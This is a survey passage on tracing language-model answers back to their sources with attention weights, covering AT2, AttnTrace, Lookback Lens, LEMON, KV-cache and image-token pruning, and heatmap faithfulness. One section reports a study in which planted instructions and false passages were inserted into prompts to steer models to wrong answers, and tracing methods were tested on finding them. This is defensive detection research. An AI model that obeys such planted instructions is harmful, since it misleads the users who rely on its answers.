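Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the weights but learn a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, has four training steps:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's answers to them.
2. For each prompt, mask every source token with a probability of one half and record the new probability of a sentence in the answer. Repeat this 32 times.
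3. For each head, record how much attention weight the sentence gives to each source token.
4. Find the coefficients with which the heads' combined weights best predict the recorded probabilities.

The score of a source in a new prompt, such as a sentence or a passage, is then

score(source) = Σₕ θₕ · Aₕ(source)

where Aₕ is the weight that head h gives to the source and θₕ is the head's coefficient. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as average attention, so the coefficients are all that AT2 adds to the raw weights.

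Weighting the heads by coefficients can reverse a ranking. Suppose one head gives sentence A a weight of 0.30 and sentence B a weight of 0.05, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.50. With a simple average, B leads by 0.275 to 0.175. If the first head has a coefficient of 0.9 and the second has 0.1, A leads by 0.275 to 0.095.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran two deletion tests on new examples. The first tests whether the top few inputs matter by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring the fall in the answer's log-probability. The second removes random sets of sources and checks whether the total score of the remaining ones predicts the answer's probability. The second test is closer to the size reading, because it requires the scores to be additive.

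AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention weights and gradient scores. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer, which takes at least 32 extra runs of the language model per answer. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one run. Training takes about 64,000 runs, so AT2 saves compute overall only after roughly 2,000 answers.

The coefficients help some models more than others. Average attention did especially badly for Phi-3.5-mini. When asked about a kicker's shortest field goal, that model also listed the distances of all three of his field goals. AT2 highlighted words related to this statement, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

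#### Finding planted passages

An independent comparison gave AT2 mixed results. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) altered long prompts by adding text that led the model to a wrong answer, then checked whether each method could find that text. In three collections, the added text was an instruction to give the wrong answer, repeated five times. In the other three, it was five passages with false information. Each method selected five passages, and the table shows the share that contained added text.

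| Method | Instructions: MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | False information: NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 77% | 72% | 81% | 87% | 75% | 84% |
| AT2 | 87% | 86% | 95% | 66% | 66% | 60% |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 96% | 99% | 96% | 95% | 89% |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 21% | 19% | 24% | 27% | 34% |

AT2 was better than average attention at finding instructions but worse at finding false information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful attention heads differ between tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that general training data worked about as well as data from the task itself, but their tasks did not include planted text.

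Leave-one-out did worst because it misses repeated evidence, and every prompt contained five texts that led to the same wrong answer.

Repetition is a problem for attention too. If m tokens have identical keys, softmax gives them identical weights, so none can exceed 1/m. With ten such tokens, the limit is 0.10, and an irrelevant token may score higher. AttnTrace reduces the competition in four steps:

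1. It draws a random 40% of the passages.
2. It runs the model on these passages together with the original answer.
3. It scores each passage by the average weight of its five highest-weighted tokens, because a few tokens, such as full stops, draw most of a passage's weight.
4. It repeats this 30 times and averages the scores.

If a draw contains only four of the ten competing tokens, the limit rises to 0.25. This sampling takes extra time. On MuSiQue, AttnTrace took about 22 seconds per answer, compared with 2 seconds for average attention and 192 for leave-one-out.

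The published formula also adds some noise because it divides each passage's total by all 30 rounds, including those that left the passage out. A passage appears in 12 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so chance alone can shift its score by about a fifth.

Wang and colleagues also removed the five passages that AttnTrace identified and ran the model again. With three planted texts, the share of answers that followed them fell from 77% to 1% on MuSiQue and from 49% to 4% on NQ. This is direct evidence that these passages, as a group, produced the wrong answers.

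Llama 3.1 8B could trace answers from GPT-5, whose attention weights are not public. It found 92% of the planted instructions and 97% of the false passages. The planted texts contain the wrong answer or arguments for it, so a model can find them by matching them with the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama's attention reflects how GPT-5 works, and it is consistent with Chlenski and colleagues' finding that one model's attention explains almost none of another's responses to deletion.

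#### Selecting heads by replacing the evidence

In *MultAttnAttrib*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) used only eight attention heads to trace answers to their sources in long documents with text and images. To choose the heads, they ran the model twice on each of 90 questions with known evidence, the second time replacing the evidence with text or an image of the same size from another document. They selected the heads whose attention to the evidence's positions fell most. Because the replacement occupies the same positions, a head that attends to them regardless of content shows no fall.

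For comparison, they also chose heads by attention alone, preferring those that gave the evidence more weight than the rest of the document. They tested both sets of heads on Qwen3-VL-30B with 608 other questions.

| Location of the evidence | F1, heads chosen by attention | F1, heads chosen by replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.595 | 0.596 |
| Image | 0.712 | 0.776 |
| Text and image | 0.521 | 0.582 |

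Replacing the evidence made no difference for text but helped noticeably with images. Tran and colleagues describe their selection as causal, but they measure the effect on the head's attention, not on the answer. A head's attention can track the evidence closely even when the head has little effect on what the model writes.

The researchers had a model write each question and answer from a chosen passage or image, and the tracer had to find that source. A good score therefore shows that the tracer can find evidence supporting a given answer, not that the evidence influenced the answer. Supporting evidence may be all a user wants from a citation. If so, methods that ignore attention can be judged by the same scores, and one that prompts the model to cite its sources reached 0.764 on text.

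#### Following an answer back through a conversation

In a long conversation, an answer may depend on something the model wrote earlier, which itself depended on something else. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline's AI agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depends on the customer's health reason for cancelling and on an insurance record that the agent had looked up. A single pass of attention-based tracing instead pointed to the cancellation confirmation, which doesn't mention insurance.

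Tokengeist applies the same tracer repeatedly. It scores all earlier turns and keeps the top three. If the model wrote one of these turns, Tokengeist traces that turn too. If a turn is the output of a tool, such as a database search, Tokengeist moves to the request that produced it. A path ends at text from the user or the system prompt, or after eight steps.

Tang and colleagues tested this on customer-service conversations from a collection called TauBench. The table gives results with Llama 3.1 8B as the tracing model. The last tracer compares passages by meaning, without using attention, and its figures are averages over four models.

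| Tracer | Original sources found, one pass | Original sources found, repeated | F1 for links, one pass | F1 for links, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 18.6% | 89.1% | 20.3 | 52.5 |
| AT2 | 21.0% | 88.0% | 17.0 | 40.3 |
| AttnTrace | 35.5% | 76.8% | 14.7 | 20.2 |
| Similarity of meaning | 39.8% | 76.5% | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Repetition accounts for most of the gain in finding original sources, since even the tracer without attention found 76.5% of them. Attention contributed more to identifying the links between turns. AT2's learned coefficients didn't help here, but they did with Qwen2.5-7B, where they reached an F1 of 62.8 for links, compared with 55.0 for average attention.

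These figures measure agreement with reference graphs that language models drew and people partly checked. GPT-4.1 had written the agent's side of the conversations, so Llama's weights could not show what had influenced the original text. In a smaller test where Llama traced conversations it had generated itself, repetition raised the share of original sources found from 31.3% to 89.3%, so the improvement doesn't depend on tracing another model's text.

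### Detecting unsupported statements

Language models sometimes add details that are missing from the text they were asked to summarise or contradict it. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that this happens when a model attends too little to the supplied text and too much to its own output. For each head, they compute

lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

where C is the average weight per token of the supplied text and N is the average weight per token the model has generated so far.

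This ratio compares the average weight per token, so it is not the share of attention on the supplied text. If a head gives a total weight of 0.80 to an article of 1,000 tokens and 0.20 to 50 tokens of summary, C is 0.0008 and N is 0.004. The ratio is only 0.17, although most of the weight is on the article.

Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and train a linear classifier on the averages to predict whether the stretch is supported. GPT-4o labelled the training examples, and its labels matched human judgement for 97% of a sample of 70.

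They compared the classifier with one trained on the model's hidden vectors. The table gives AUC, multiplied by 100, for classifiers applied to a task they were not trained on. In the first two rows, the boundaries of each stretch to be classified are known in advance. In the last two, the classifier judges every window of eight tokens.

| Classifier | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
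|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, known boundaries | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Hidden vectors (layer 28), known boundaries | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Lookback ratios, windows | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Hidden vectors (layer 28), windows | 57.7 | 58.8 |

The attention classifier transferred better in the window test, which is closer to real use, but it was far from reliable. Within a single task, the hidden vectors did better on windows, with AUCs above 95 compared with 85 to 87 for the ratios.

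Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier while the model was generating text. The model produced eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, and the program kept the one the classifier rated as best supported. The share of correct summaries for articles in a news collection rose from 49.0% to 58.6%.

The classifier can work even if the highest-weighted token isn't the most influential, because it only needs patterns of attention that recur with unsupported statements. It can also learn from heads in which a low ratio accompanies supported statements. For the same reason, its success doesn't establish that inattention causes the errors. The classifier also doesn't identify which passage the model neglected.

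#### Moving a detector to another model

The pattern of lookback ratios across heads can differ almost completely from one model to the next. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same unsupported token, the correlation between the ratios of heads in the same position in the two models was only 0.04.

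This is unsurprising, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Swapping two heads, along with the parts of the output transformation that belong to them, leaves the layer's output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a classifier with a separate coefficient for "layer 30, head 13" to work on a different model.

LEMON treats the tokens as points in a network and the attention weights as the links between them. It applies the same learned rules to every head in a layer, so renumbering the heads doesn't affect the result. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, and repeated this until each of the six had been the test model.

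| Detector | Mean AUC on models left out of training |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 51.5 |
| Lookback Lens, after matching heads between models | 57.1 |
| Probability the model gave each token | 59.8 |
| LEMON, token probabilities only | 64.5 |
| LEMON, attention only | 65.6 |
| LEMON, both | 69.4 |

Lookback Lens scored close to 50, the AUC expected from guessing. Matching the heads helped a little, and LEMON's design helped much more. But a version of LEMON that used only token probabilities reached 64.5, so the attention weights added about five points. LEMON's AUC of 69.4 may be enough to select text for checking, but not to remove it automatically.

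### Discarding tokens with little attention

While a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token in each attention layer. This KV cache grows with the length of the text and can take up much of a computer's memory. H2O, which Zhang, Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps only the most recent tokens and those that have accumulated the most attention. SnapKV, from 2024, selects prompt tokens separately for each head, based on how much attention they receive from the last part of the prompt.

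These methods use the weights in the opposite direction from a heatmap. They don't need the highest-weighted tokens to matter most, only the lowest-weighted ones to matter little. The earlier formula for erasing a word shows why this is a safer assumption. Let δ be the total weight of the discarded tokens in one head, k the weighted average of the value vectors that remain, and d that of the discarded ones. For the head's output, the formula becomes

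change = δ(k − d)

If δ is 0.02, the output moves by only 2% of the difference between the two averages, k and d. A low total weight therefore limits the immediate effect of discarding tokens, unless their value vectors are very long. A high total weight does not guarantee a large effect, because k and d may be nearly the same.

There are still several ways for pruning to fail:

- **Later questions:** a token that has received little attention so far may be the answer to the user's next question. SnapKV reduces this risk by using the end of the prompt, where the current question often is, but it can't anticipate a new one.
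- **Many small weights:** a thousand discarded tokens with weights of 0.0003 have a total weight of 0.30.
- **Long value vectors:** a token with a low weight can still contribute a lot to the output.

The correction for vector length that Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested could reduce the last problem. But they removed the highest-scoring tokens, whereas pruning removes the lowest-scoring ones, so their results don't show how much memory the correction would save.

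Attention sinks are less of a problem for pruning than for heatmaps. H2O keeps a sink token because it receives a large attention weight, which is the right choice if the model depends on that token.

#### Removing whole passages

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, pruning whole passages from the prompt. Questions in the HotpotQA collection come with several passages, only two of which are needed for the answer. The researchers had the model answer once, scored the passages with AT2, and had the model answer again using only the highest-scoring ones. On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers for each model they tested. It helped more than pruning by average attention or by a linear model fitted with 32 extra runs.

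They used a version of AT2 trained on other HotpotQA questions, so the gain may be smaller on an unfamiliar task. Better answers also don't prove that the scores are faithful. If an irrelevant passage had misled the model, a faithful tracer would score that passage highly and keep it, and the second answer might be wrong again. Accuracy is the right test for pruning, but it measures whether the tracer finds useful passages, which aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the first answer.

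#### Dropping parts of an image

Vision-language models turn an image into hundreds or thousands of tokens, each representing a small patch. FastV, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, ranks these tokens by the average attention they receive in an early layer and drops the lowest-ranked ones. Its best-known setting drops half of the image tokens after the second layer.

As with the KV cache, this pruning only requires low-ranked patches to be dispensable on average, and accuracy would fall if they weren't. Recent findings give two reasons to doubt attention scores from such an early layer. First, Tran and colleagues found that the heads in Qwen3-VL-30B most responsive to evidence in images were concentrated in layers 22 to 36. Pruning based on other heads in layer 2 may discard a patch that these later heads would have used.

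Second, a patch can matter through the text the model writes about it. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an image in which an officer's cap was important evidence. The cap ranked 164th of 176 patches when they counted only direct contributions to the answer, but 2nd when they also counted contributions through words in the model's reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge". Pruning the half of the patches with the lowest direct scores would have removed the cap.

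Average accuracy over many questions can hide such losses. If most questions concern large objects, a method can discard small details and lose little accuracy, but a user who asks about one of those details will get a poor answer. Reporting accuracy separately for questions about small objects would make this failure easier to detect.

### Heatmaps as evidence about reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. An attention heatmap over the image or prompt may seem to confirm that they reflect what the model used. That conclusion relies on the top-input reading for a single output, including all three steps from weight to influence. A pruned model's accuracy would fall if the reading were wrong, but a heatmap has no accuracy score, so researchers have to test the reading separately.

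Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of tracing evidence in vision-language models. They ranked the tokens of the image and the prompt, removed them in that order, and tracked the probability of the model's original response. In a second test, they started without these tokens and restored them in the same order. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B.

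| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Relevance propagation (AttnLRP) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| VTRACE | 0.18 | 0.61 |

VTRACE is Yuan and colleagues' own method. It corrects the raw attention weights in three ways:

1. It includes the value vectors. From each one, it subtracts the average for all image tokens or all text tokens, then measures how far the remainder, multiplied by the attention weight, points in the direction of the layer's output.
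2. It adds up all the paths from an input token to the response, including those through the written reasoning.
3. It masks the image, the text and both together to estimate how much each contributes, and rescales the image scores to match.

For the second correction, suppose a patch has a direct score of 0.1 for the answer, a score of 0.5 for "badge" and a score of 0.4 for "wearing". "Badge" has a score of 0.6 for the answer, and "wearing" has a score of 0.5 for it. Without a discount for longer paths, the patch's total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

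Yuan and colleagues found that leaving out the indirect paths lowered the insertion score most, from 0.610 to 0.470. The score was 0.599 without the subtraction of averages and 0.602 without the rescaling. The tests keep the original reasoning in place while the input changes, so they measure support for the response as a whole, not what the model would have written if the evidence had been missing from the start.

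#### Attention on the right region, with the wrong description

Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined in *SPD-Faith Bench* whether models describe images correctly when their attention is in the right place. They built 3,000 pairs of images that differ in one to five details. An object may change colour, move or disappear. The researchers asked 12 models to find and explain the differences.

The models were often better at detecting that something had changed than at describing the change. GLM-4.5V detected a difference in 92.5% of the pairs with several changes, but scored 58.3% on a measure of how well its written reasoning matched the real differences. These figures come from the models' answers, so they don't depend on how one interprets attention.

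Lv and colleagues then compared attention maps with the text and illustrated two kinds of failure. In one, the model gives almost no weight to the region that changed and appears to guess. In the other, the highest weights fall on the right region, but the description is wrong. A user who checked only the heatmap would conclude that the model had based its description on the right evidence.

Lv and colleagues explain the first failure by a decline in attention to the image as the reasoning gets longer. Some decline is expected anyway, because attention weights sum to 1 and the number of image tokens is fixed. With equal weights, 1,000 image tokens would get half the attention in a sequence of 2,000 tokens and a quarter in one of 4,000. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using the image. They also developed a correction, SAGE, that made the models' reasoning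 more faithful without further training. But SAGE is meant to improve both the use of visual information and its agreement with the text, so the gain can't be attributed to attention alone.

For the second failure, they conclude that the model generates a plausible explanation that overrides the visual evidence it attends to. This assumes that the evidence reached the model through the highlighted patches. The vector at a patch may carry the object's position but not its colour, or later layers may not use it. In either case, the model would have had no correct evidence to override. One could test their explanation by changing the object's colour and generating the description again. If the description stayed the same, the weight on that region would not have indicated that the model was using the object's colour.
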